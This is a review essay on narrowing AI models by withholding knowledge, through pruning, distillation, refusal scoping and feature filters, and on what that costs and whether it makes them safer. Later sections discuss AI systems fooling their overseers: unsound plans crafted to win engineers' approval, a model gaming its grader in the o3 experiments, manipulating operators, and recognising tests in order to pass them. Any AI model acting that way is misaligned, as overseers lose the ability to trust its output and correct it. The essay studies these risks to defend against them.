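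They also acknowledge that they didn't test the pruned digit and language models on anything outside the wanted task, so we don't know whether the digit network could still recognise a 7 or whether the Python model still knew any history. The history may have been lost, because random deletion damages all of a model's knowledge and repair training on Python code doesn't directly reward restoring it. But if Python skills can survive the loss of many random units, other knowledge may survive too. Gradient routing avoids part of this problem by giving the unwanted subject its own place in the network during pretraining, which a developer with a finished general model can no longer do.

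### Distilling into a fresh network

Pruning keeps many of the old weights, which can hold knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on only the English. The English-only model was their *oracle*, an example of how a model behaves if it has never learned the unwanted subject.

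Next they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model could no longer handle Korean. But when they fine-tuned it on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. A network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with models meant to do addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

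In these tests, even after perfect training on outputs, the old skill was easy to recover if the network started from the old weights. This counts against any fine-tuning that tries to narrow a model by correcting its outputs.

A developer usually has no oracle, because making one means pretraining on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues instead use a model that has undergone ordinary *unlearning*, which is further training to suppress a named subject. One method they tried trains the model to give all possible tokens equal probability when it reads Korean. Unlearning by itself is easy to undo. But when they distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights, the new network kept the wanted skills and was much slower to relearn the unwanted one. In some cases it came close to a model trained on filtered data.

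The protection distillation gives depends on how well the unlearning worked. In arithmetic, one unlearning method left the model 80% accurate on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another left it 62% accurate on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and distillation then gave less protection.

Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which has three steps:

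1. Suppress the unwanted subject with ordinary unlearning.
2. Damage a copy of the suppressed model by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model until it has recovered the wanted skills.

The damage follows the formula

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

where α sets how much of the old network disappears and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight becomes 40% of its old value plus 6% of a random number. A higher α made the unwanted skill harder to relearn and the repair more expensive, while β mattered much less.

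At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining, and Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is still a lot of compute for a company that wants many different specialists. But companies often distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and adding the unlearning step then takes little extra compute.

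The researchers also tried using UNDO to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and computer security from Google's Gemma-2-2B. Here they only shrank the weights by a quarter and added no noise. The model resisted seven kinds of relearning attack better than it did after unlearning alone, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but the method's advantage on a realistic model remains unproved.

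UNDO is a block-list method, because its first step needs examples of the subject to forget. An allow-list version could skip that step and train a fresh network to imitate the general model only on permitted text. If that text were Python documents, the network would be exposed to information about poisons only if a document happened to mention them. Michaud and colleagues' distilled Python models came close to this design, but they needed more data than the pruned ones. The pruned models probably needed less because they inherited so much from the general model, but the oracle experiment gives reason to distrust that inheritance.

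Developers might compromise by damaging the whole network heavily and repairing it only on permitted text. Michaud and colleagues tried a version of this with random pruning. Lee and colleagues found evidence suggesting that more damage would make the lost knowledge harder to restore, but they always suppressed the unwanted subject before damaging the network. Neither group tested whether damage followed by narrow repair is enough by itself.

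### Refusing off-topic requests

Companies more often narrow a model by training it to refuse requests outside its domain. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this *scoping* in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. One of their examples of a model that needs scoping is a shopping assistant that also gives programming advice. A well-scoped model answers requests in its domain as well as it did before and refuses all others, including kinds of request that never came up in training.

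They compared six methods on models of 7 to 8 billion weights:

- **System prompt:** instructions tell the model to refuse anything outside the permitted tasks.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model trains on good answers to permitted requests and on a stock refusal for the others.
- **Preference training:** the model learns to prefer the good answer for permitted requests and the refusal for the rest.
- **Probe:** a small separate classifier reads the model's representations and decides whether to let it answer.
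- **Circuit breaking:** training scrambles the representations of off-topic requests and keeps those of permitted ones steady.
- **Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking.**

In one experiment with Mistral-7B, the permitted tasks were six kinds of language work, such as summarising news and judging the tone of a review. The off-topic examples in training came from mathematics and programming. Yunis and colleagues then tried new kinds of off-topic request, such as biology questions.

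| Method | Quality on permitted tasks (0 to 1) | Permitted requests refused | Familiar off-topic requests refused | New kinds of off-topic request refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | not measured | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
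| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |

The last column matters most for an allow-list, because it measures protection against requests the developers didn't foresee. Fine-tuning tied for the best answers on permitted tasks but let through nearly three quarters of the new off-topic requests. The probe and circuit breaking generalised much better but refused more legitimate requests. When mathematics and programming were the permitted tasks instead, circuit breaking refused 96% of the new kinds of request, the probe 93% and fine-tuning 52%.

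Fine-tuning worked much better when the off-topic examples came from more kinds of task, and most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. So a developer needs a varied sample of off-topic subjects, not a complete list. Circuit breaking was hard to tune, and small changes in the length of training could change its performance a lot.

All these figures measure refusals, not missing knowledge. This is clearest for the probe, which blocked 91% of the new off-topic requests without changing any of the language model's weights, so removing the probe would restore the whole general model.

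In a longer version of the paper, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning and preference training changed the representations of only the words near the end of a prompt, whereas circuit breaking changed representations throughout the prompt. This may explain why circuit breaking held up better against prompts designed to get around the restriction. The off-topic knowledge apparently remained available to a fine-tuned model until it was about to reply.

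### Filtering a model's features

Hernandez's thesis on passive scoping addresses the same problem with a method that acts inside the model. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, including Hernandez, had earlier run small tests on versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights. The permitted domain was science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The original models answered 33% and 48% of questions in that domain correctly and did about as well on other subjects.

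Prompt instructions were fragile and often made the models worse without confining them to the permitted domain. Fine-tuning worked better but lowered accuracy on other subjects only modestly, as one would expect if most of the knowledge stayed in place. Simple classifiers applied to the models' representations distinguished permitted from off-topic questions more than 90% of the time at the best layers. Delcourt and colleagues used these classifiers to block most off-topic answers with little effect on permitted ones. They call their experiments quite small, and the models were weak even in the permitted domain.

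For the thesis, Hernandez built filters from sparse autoencoders, which Rathi and Radford used to find medical features for their token labels. A sparse autoencoder can also rebuild a representation from its features. If it uses only the features that matter in the permitted domain, later layers receive little information about anything else. In the bridge model, features for load and corrosion would pass through, but a feature for flattery would not.

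Hernandez found that these filters made models safer than LoRA fine-tuning or prompting did, but concluded that they could be improved. This is some of the only direct evidence for imposing an allow-list on a finished model. However, like a bottleneck or a probe, such a filter leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the filter.

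## What the restriction costs in usefulness

Restricting what a model learns can make it worse at its own job in four ways. It may learn the job more slowly, miss out on what it would have learned from other subjects, lack knowledge the job requires, or misunderstand what its users want. These problems can affect a bridge model even if its developers excluded only information that looked irrelevant.

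### Skills that depend on simpler skills

Some skills are much easier to learn after simpler ones. Michaud and colleagues measured how much the simpler skills matter, using the same kind of artificial task about odd and even numbers on which they tested pruning.

In a small version of the task, the first of two control bits selects the first two of four task bits, and the second selects the other two. The network has to say whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If the task bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the answers are:

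| Control bits that are on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1 | Odd |
| Second | 1, 1 | 2 | Even |
| Both | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | Odd |

A network that can do the first two rows can get the third by combining their answers, because an odd number plus an even number is odd. A network trained only on examples of the third kind has no such answers to combine. Any three of the four task bits give no hint of the answer, just as one coin flip gave no hint of whether two flips differed. Training proceeds by small improvements, and here almost no change improves the network's answers until it uses all four bits together.

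Michaud and colleagues' version had four control bits, each assigned four of 64 task bits. With all four control bits on, the network had to count the ones among 16 task bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion samples. Those 27 typically needed fewer than 200 million samples. When they trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, none learned it within two billion samples.

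They suggest that a successful network computes the four simple answers in its first hidden layer and combines them in the next. Consistent with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned the combined task less often and much more slowly. But even these networks did better with the simple tasks than without them, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

A developer who filtered the training text down to finished bridge designs might run into the same problem. The network needs simpler skills for the task, but whoever writes the allow-list could easily leave them out. Algebra and geometry are obvious ones to include, but nobody can list all the smaller skills that a language model learns before it can read a brief.

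Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that the effect may be much weaker on real ones. Partial knowledge helps with most real skills. For example, a model that learns a little mechanics will design slightly better bridges. The researchers also point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail completely, but not how often it does. Developers can avoid the problem by training a broad model first and narrowing it afterwards, though some of the unwanted knowledge may survive.

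### Help from other subjects

Even when narrow training works, text on other subjects may improve the model. Computer code is the best-studied case. According to *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), earlier researchers found that training on code can improve reasoning on tasks unrelated to programming, and suggested that this is because code is logically consistent and less ambiguous than ordinary language. If code does improve reasoning in this way, a developer who removes it from a bridge model's training text might weaken the model's reasoning about loads.

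In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from a collection of 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs. They replaced the missing code with more text from the other sources, so both models were trained on the same amount. The model with code was better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. The difference was 47.16% on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard problems, but almost zero on the easier problems of GSM8K.

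The earlier studies may have reached the opposite conclusion because their code data included mixed documents, such as web pages that surround short pieces of code with explanation. Zhao and colleagues kept those documents in the training data for both models. They also found that replacing some of the mathematics text with text that sets out its reasoning in clear steps raised mathematics scores by 17.56% on average. Much of the benefit credited to code may come from documents that show reasoning, whatever their subject, and a filter that sorts text by subject could remove many of them.

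It is hard to guess which subjects will help each other. In the same experiments, adding mathematics text raised scores on CodeForces competitive programming problems by 37.11% but lowered scores on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code, by 17.30%. All these comparisons measure how much a subject helps compared with more text on everything else, which is the right comparison for a developer with plenty of permitted text. A developer who has already used all the permitted text can't replace what the filter removes, and may lose more.

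Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, studied what happens when the permitted text is scarce. They trained models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion weights on code alone and on mixtures with 30% or 70% ordinary text. Ordinary text helped small models predict code when they had little code to learn from. But at about 0.9 billion weights, the models trained only on code did better at every amount of code. The mixed models in this comparison were trained on just as much code, plus the ordinary text, so the ordinary text made them worse without displacing any code.

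This is encouraging for narrow training, although Luo and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted professional code, not whether they could follow a request in English. Their clearest example of ordinary text helping also comes from extending their fitted curves to a model of 32 million weights, far smaller than any they trained. Much less has been written about bridge engineering than about programming, so a bridge model is more likely to need training text from other subjects.

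A model probably benefits most from learning subjects closely related to its task. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports over 1,000 training runs on different programming languages and recommends balancing the pairs that benefit most from each other, such as the closely related JavaScript and TypeScript. If other subjects behave similarly, developers can exclude distant subjects with little loss of usefulness but will lose more by excluding closely related ones. The filtering and masking experiments fit this, since removing medicine or biology mostly harmed the model's performance in nearby sciences.

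*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can have large unintended effects on another. Researchers will probably take a while to answer it, because pretraining experiments on data selection are slow and can be expensive and error-prone, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

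### Specialised models against general ones

General models usually outscored specialised ones in comparisons from 2025 and 2026, though these comparisons may not directly measure how much usefulness a model loses by being narrow. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested scientific reasoning in real experimental settings. Four models specialised for science averaged 25.0%, and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a paper by the developers of a very large general model, compared that model with a biology specialist trained on the same underlying biological data. On a task about protein fluorescence, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57.

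Size probably explains much of these gaps. Intern-S1-Pro's developers credit both its larger size and its stronger general reasoning, and *Science Edge Evaluation* does not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of differences in scale and training.

Medicine allows a fairer comparison, because researchers can test medical models against the general models they came from. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical research, some medical models did about as well as their general counterparts and several did worse. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compares general and medical models that interpret medical images. Without further training, the medical models did better on some kinds of image, but the general models overtook them after light fine-tuning. When both groups got the same fine-tuning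 and were tested on unfamiliar kinds of image, the general models had a small lead that could be due to chance.

Specialised models sometimes do better than general ones. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), Google's medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat nearly all the general models at telling specific disorders apart, but was weaker at open-ended work such as writing treatment plans. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes FitOne-8B, a fitness model built by further training the general model Qwen3-8B. FitOne-8B scored 78.51 on a certification exam for strength coaches, compared with Qwen3-8B's 69.64. Its average on general tests was also higher, at 70.83 compared with 67.90.

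FitOne's general scores show why most of these comparisons reveal little about the proposal. Like many current specialists, FitOne is a general model with extra training, and it presumably retains most of what Qwen3-8B had learned about history or chemistry. Such comparisons measure how much extra training helps, but evaluating the proposal requires measuring how much usefulness a model loses when it lacks knowledge outside its task.

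Small networks trained on puzzles are better evidence, because they have learned nothing else. One described in *Less is More* (2025) has only 7 million weights and solved 85.3% of a set of hard mazes. A version of it solved 74.7% of a set of very hard Sudokus called Sudoku-Extreme. According to *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), every large reasoning model tested on that set scored zero, including DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights. But those scores come from older papers, so they are a poor guide to current models. A general model allowed to write and run a program could probably solve the Sudokus easily.

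The small network also needed a lot of help. Its developers made 1,000 shuffled versions of each training Sudoku, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes its strong results to such extra data combined with intensive supervision and the pooling of several attempts. It did much less well on ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle has its own rule that the solver must infer from two or three examples, scoring 7.8% compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on a different set of puzzles from the same test. Narrow training seems to work best when the rules stay the same, as they do in much of structural mechanics but not in dealing with an unusual site or an unclear brief.

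The closest thing to the bridge model is Mini-Enedina, a small language model described in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its developers trained it only on 60,000 synthetic examples of one kind of engineering calculation, the analysis of shafts under load. No engineer has assessed its answers, and the developers haven't compared it with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, though they call this a priority. That comparison would show much more about how much usefulness is lost with an allow-list than another comparison of medical models would.

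### Knowledge that the job requires

More data or computing power can sometimes make up for slow learning, but they can't replace knowledge that the task requires. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action.

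The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent can be given any goal that consists of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, it might have to repair a machine step by step, or else find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, and it must choose its actions without randomness.

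If P is the true probability of some change in the environment, then someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its actions can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose a robot's welds hold 90% of the time, and its owner offers it two goals. It can press a red button and then make 100 welds of which at most 70 hold, or press a blue button and then make 100 welds of which more than 70 hold. A competent robot presses the blue button, because that goal is much more likely to succeed. The owner repeats the offer with higher thresholds, and near 90 the robot switches to red. The robot's choices reveal how often its welds hold, so it must have that information in some form, even if it never uses it to plan.

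With P at 0.9, δ at 0.1 and goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.045. With up to 10,001 subgoals, this limit falls to 0.0045. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate world model, except when it comes to rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit at 101 subgoals is 0.0047, almost five times P, so the agent could know almost nothing about that event and still meet the conditions.

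Limiting an agent to a short list of goals isn't enough to keep it from learning how its environment works. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for all goals up to a given length, but their proof uses only n of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. It also proves a version for less general agents.

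The theorem nevertheless allows for many narrow systems that have no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its first action doesn't need one. A program that answers one question about a girder is closer to such an agent than a robot that runs a building site is.

The theorem also covers only the environment in which the agent pursues its goals. If that environment is a load simulator, the agent has to know how girders respond, but it doesn't have to know anything about clients. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) puts it, a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. But if the job is to get a bridge approved and built, the environment includes planners and clients. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that reliably achieves many different goals in that environment must have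 learned how those people react, whatever method was used to train it.

Real environments don't meet these conditions exactly, and real agents fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate world model from them, and its average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. So the result probably doesn't depend on perfect competence, though these environments were tiny.

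### Understanding what people want

Even a job that is purely calculation begins with a person's request. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a machine translation system can know a great deal and still only translate. To translate well, it needs to know about human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects, and its developers have strong incentives to add more knowledge. Its training keeps it on the task, although nobody has formally defined translation.

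Drexler also doubts that sharp boundaries between subjects are efficient. A component that translates chemistry textbooks, for example, would benefit from what other components have learned about mathematics. He thinks broad knowledge can help with safety too. A system that had learned from news, history, law and fiction could predict which actions people would disapprove of, and developers could use these predictions to constrain other systems' plans.

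This qualifies his 2015 proposal without withdrawing it. He still thinks tight limits on knowledge could restrict what AI systems can do, but he also thinks some tasks need broad and integrated knowledge of the human world. He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and warns that the same understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit. His example also depends on a system trained only to translate, whereas someone using a general language model as a translator can also ask it to do other things.

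A more general argument is that people want only a few of the things a capable system could do, and it takes information to single them out. Choosing one of 1,024 possible footbridges, for example, takes ten bits. If the client's brief rules out seven eighths of them, it supplies three bits. The other seven concern things the client didn't think to mention, such as railings that children can't climb. A system that understands people can supply many of these bits itself, while one that doesn't must ask or choose more or less at random. On this view, excluding knowledge of people limits how useful a system can be, however well its developers train it.

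A model that knows little about people can get some of the information it lacks from written specifications. Building codes, for example, give numbers for railing heights and acceptable movement, and the rules of Go fully defined winning for AlphaGo. The restriction therefore reduces usefulness least where people have already written down what they want in detail.

Few jobs are as well specified as Go. Written specifications tend to omit things people care about, which is a large part of why people want a system that can work out what its users mean. Some jobs may also be easiest to do by imitating human thinking, and a system that learns to do this also learns about people. Even an abstract puzzle can contain clues about the person who designed it. A system that is brilliant at proving theorems or designing molecules still needs people, or another system that understands people, to turn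 its results into something people want.

Developers could divide the work as in Drexler's earlier design for an engineering system, where one component talks to the client and passes a formal specification to the components that do the designing. The designing components can then work without knowledge of people. But they can't account for anything the client wanted that the specification doesn't express, and the component that talks to the client still needs that knowledge of people.

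### Competition

Companies also have to consider what their rivals sell. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models are useful because they have broad knowledge and abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that limiting a model's abilities can conflict with commercial aims. Its example is coding, which is very valuable to legitimate customers but can also help people break into computers.

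Tools may also be less useful than agents even when both contain the same knowledge. An agent doesn't have to wait for someone to approve each step. It can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem, so its answers may be better as well as faster. If so, customers will prefer agents, and a company that sells only tools will lose business.

However, this is mainly an argument against limiting what a system does. A bridge model with a strict allow-list could still run thousands of load simulations overnight without human approval, so limiting its knowledge need not slow it down. It would be at a disadvantage only where the useful data or the next step lay outside its permitted subjects.

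How much companies lose by keeping people in charge depends on the job. The *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* reports his claim that companies can let AI systems propose excellent options and leave the high-level strategic decisions to people without becoming less competitive. His reasons are that such decisions are less urgent than most and that people can evaluate the options. The summary's author is "fairly sceptical" of this claim. The doubts seem justified for trading or defending a computer network, where a few minutes can matter a great deal, but much less so for a bridge, which takes years to approve and build.

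How much a restriction hurts a company also depends on whether its rivals face the same one. A company whose restricted model is slightly worse than its rivals' may lose many customers. If a law or an insurer imposes the restriction on every company, none loses customers to the others because of it, although customers still get a slightly worse product. Aguirre's proposed ban on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would protect the makers of narrower systems in this way.

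Without such rules, companies will probably start with the restrictions that burden them least. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term *safety tax* for the complexity a safety method adds and the general ability it removes, and argues that developers are more likely to use methods with a low tax. In some markets, the tax for making a model narrow could be small. Luo and colleagues note that programming models tend to be small partly because programmers want suggestions to appear almost immediately while they type. Small specialist models have an advantage there even without the restriction.

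### Pricing a restriction

A developer could put a price on a restriction by adding two amounts:

price = cost of the extra compute needed for equal on-task performance + value of the jobs the model can no longer do

To estimate the extra compute, the developer needs a test of the intended job, preferably one that isn't used in training and includes rare but important cases such as the unusual clay. The developer then trains ordinary models with different amounts of compute and finds the one that matches the restricted model on the test. If that model used 94% as much compute, the restricted model needs about 1/0.94 = 1.06 times its current compute to make up the difference.

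By this measure, the gradient masking that Shilov and colleagues used to remove biology would require only about 1.06 times the compute for a history tutor, but about 1.6 times for a pharmacist's assistant.

This calculation assumes that the restricted model improves with compute about as fast as an ordinary one. The networks that trained only on Michaud and colleagues' combined task showed no sign of doing so. If the developer cannot buy enough compute to close the gap, they should count the job as one the restricted model cannot do.

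Losing some of a model's uses can easily matter more than paying for extra compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bridge model costs $10 million to train and earns $20 million a year. A 6% increase in compute adds a one-time cost of $600,000. If the model can no longer write notices to residents about road closures, and those contracts bring in 4% of revenue, the company loses $800,000 every year.

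Products that use the same general model can also share its training cost. A general model that costs $100 million to train and serves 50 products costs $2 million per product, a fifth of what the separate bridge model costs. Modular pretraining could recover much of this saving, since Roland and colleagues used it to get several restricted versions of a model from one training run.

Developers will want to use small models to estimate how much the restriction reduces usefulness before they train a large one, but the results may be misleading. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, ordinary text helped small models that had little code to learn from and harmed larger ones. A small trial could therefore suggest that excluding ordinary text is harmful when it would improve the full-sized model. Developers should repeat the estimate at several sizes and check whether the reduction grows or shrinks.

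## Whether missing knowledge stays missing and makes a model safer

Giving up some of a model's usefulness makes sense only if it makes the model safer. For that, the harm has to depend on the missing knowledge, and the knowledge has to stay missing while people use the model. The most detailed arguments that harm depends on the missing knowledge concern knowledge of people, which is also among the hardest kinds to withhold, because people write nearly all the text that models train on.

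### Judging a design that looks good

Suppose a city asks an AI system to plan its mass transit network. The city's engineers test the system on data from an imaginary city, then from stranger ones, and each time it produces a plan that looks sensible, with supporting figures. Whether they should trust it with the real city depends partly on what it knows about engineers. If it knows only about vehicles, tracks and timetables, it has few ways to make a bad plan look good, so a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what convinces engineers, it may have learned to produce convincing plans, some of which are unsound.

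In a hypothetical case, half the plans are sound, and the engineers approve 90% of the sound plans and 10% of the unsound ones, so 90% of the approved plans are sound. If the system learns enough about the engineers to get 60% of its unsound plans approved, the share of approved plans that are sound falls to 60%, even though the plans are no worse and the engineers are just as careful.

The system's ignorance doesn't make the engineers' check completely independent. If they spot a flaw, they will adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may accept a plan with a flaw they can't see. But they might do this twenty times, whereas training can adjust a system millions of times, so their adjustments create much weaker pressure towards plans that fool them.

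The engineers can also test a system that knows about them. They could train it on their quick judgements and then examine its plans carefully. If the plans hold up, the system probably isn't exploiting errors the engineers make when they judge quickly. The test doesn't help with flaws they would miss however long they looked, which is where the system's ignorance of the engineers would be most valuable.

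### Bugs and manipulation

Information about people can make an ordinary programming mistake much worse. While OpenAI researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the raters disliked most. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by the next morning the model had learned to write nothing else. A similar bug in a system that only searches for short proofs would probably just produce useless proofs.

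Manipulation is the more obvious danger. A system that can predict which mistakes its operators will make and which safeguards they will forget has much of what it needs to get around them. Some researchers describe modelling people as "close" to manipulating them, but this is vague. A police department might train a simple program to predict which crimes its detectives will solve. Those predictions would be useful to a criminal, but nobody expects the program to use them to commit crimes.

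The argument is stronger when it rests on what developers can check. If they can partly see what a model is computing, they can probably tell calculations about girders from calculations about people. Telling an honest explanation from a manipulative one is much harder, because both draw on the same knowledge of the reader. A ban on modelling people at all would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them.

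A related proposal is to withhold texts about how AI models work and how developers test and monitor them, because a model that behaves well only during tests must be able to recognise a test.

### The behaviorist genie

The best-known design along these lines is the behaviorist genie, described on Arbital, the reference site that also hosts Yudkowsky's article on epistemic exclusion. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses "genie" to mean an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie* describes one that can't model minds in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. The name comes from behaviorism, the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, which avoided talking about people's inner mental lives.

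The restriction would make it harder for the AI to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and somewhat harder for it to improve itself. It would also stop the AI from simulating people in so much detail that the simulations might be conscious, and from modelling distant, hostile superintelligences. The AI could still understand materials and machines well enough to produce very important technology.

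To build such an AI, developers would need a class of models of people that are clearly too simple to be conscious, and a reliable way to detect when the AI starts to model a person. They would also need to detect when it models anything people have affected, which for a model that designs bridges includes traffic, building codes and the brief itself. Excluding alien civilisations may be easier, because none have been observed and the gap shouldn't damage the rest of the AI's knowledge. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject, but this would be very difficult if the AI took up a new one every second. Arbital also concedes that the restriction is severe and would rule out many obvious ways of getting an AI to learn what people value.

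In a comment on the article, Christiano gives two reasons to think the idea isn't worth pursuing yet. He would find it shocking if people gave up so much capability for safety, unless the world became very well coordinated and every other reasonable approach had failed. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier. If developers can control an AI only as long as it doesn't think about people, he thinks something is deeply wrong and will somehow cause trouble.

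The first objection is strong for a general-purpose system and weaker for a bridge model. The second seems less convincing now than when Christiano wrote it, because developers already work with models they only partly control. In the o3 experiments, the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about its grader. This indicates a fault in its training, as Christiano would expect, but a model with less knowledge of graders might do less damage while the developers looked for the fault.

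### What oversight teaches a model

Keeping a model ignorant of people also conflicts with another safety method, in which people oversee the model's reasoning as well as its conclusions. Feedback on results can contain very little information about people, as when a program compares a predicted measurement with the real one. But when people grade the reasoning, they reveal what they find clear, suspicious or persuasive, and a model trained on those grades will learn this.

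Overseeing a model can teach it about people, and how much this matters depends on the model's job. A sales assistant has to learn so much about people anyway that oversight adds almost nothing, but a physics model might get most of its knowledge of people from its overseers. So oversight interferes most with keeping a model ignorant of people in technical jobs, where doing so would otherwise be most practical.

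Giving up this kind of oversight creates a different risk, because a system that learns to reason by trial and error, without human guidance, may reason in ways that nobody understands. Developers could use automatic checks instead, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof, but such programs exist for few kinds of reasoning.

The choice also depends on how capable the system is. A system that is somewhat better than people at physics but has learned almost nothing about people would have difficulty deceiving them. A far more capable system might learn about people quickly once it had a reason to, for instance if they controlled resources useful for its task. Developers could hope that a system trained under close oversight had learned to be helpful, but would have less reason to hope this of one that had never learned about people. Ignorance therefore looks like a reasonable protection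 for systems of limited capability, but a poor one for systems much more capable than their operators.

### Harm that needs no knowledge of people

Some harms don't depend on knowledge of people. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, johnswentworth imagines someone asking a future language model how to build a cheap fusion generator in a garage. The design works as promised, and the user shares the plans online. The user never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though the model would have said yes.

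Nobody in this story manipulated anyone, and the model didn't need to know how to. A model that understood people better might have guessed that the user would want a warning. The case for keeping a model ignorant of people is therefore strongest where the danger is that it will influence the people who judge or control it. To guard against dangerous designs, developers have to restrict the model's technical knowledge or have someone check its designs for misuse.

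### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave evidence for it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can combine such evidence. They replaced the names of five real cities, including Paris and Lagos, with codes such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short documents per city. Each document gave only the distance or direction between the coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and it usually takes three to locate it, so no single document could identify the city.

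They then asked the model which city it was, without showing it any of the documents or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city 56% of the time. When asked about local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The trained model had therefore probably worked out the locations during training, rather than by recalling the documents when asked.

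In another test, each training document contained a single coin flip. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The fine-tuned models often gave the wrong bias, but the probabilities assigned by 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4 were enough to tell the two coins apart.

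Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and thought the models of the time were unlikely to use it on dangerous subjects. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared them on, and both models are now old, so the finding is less reassuring about current models. However, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text did no better than guessing on biothreat questions when the options were hidden. Models of that size learned little from any hints that remained in the 550 billion tokens.

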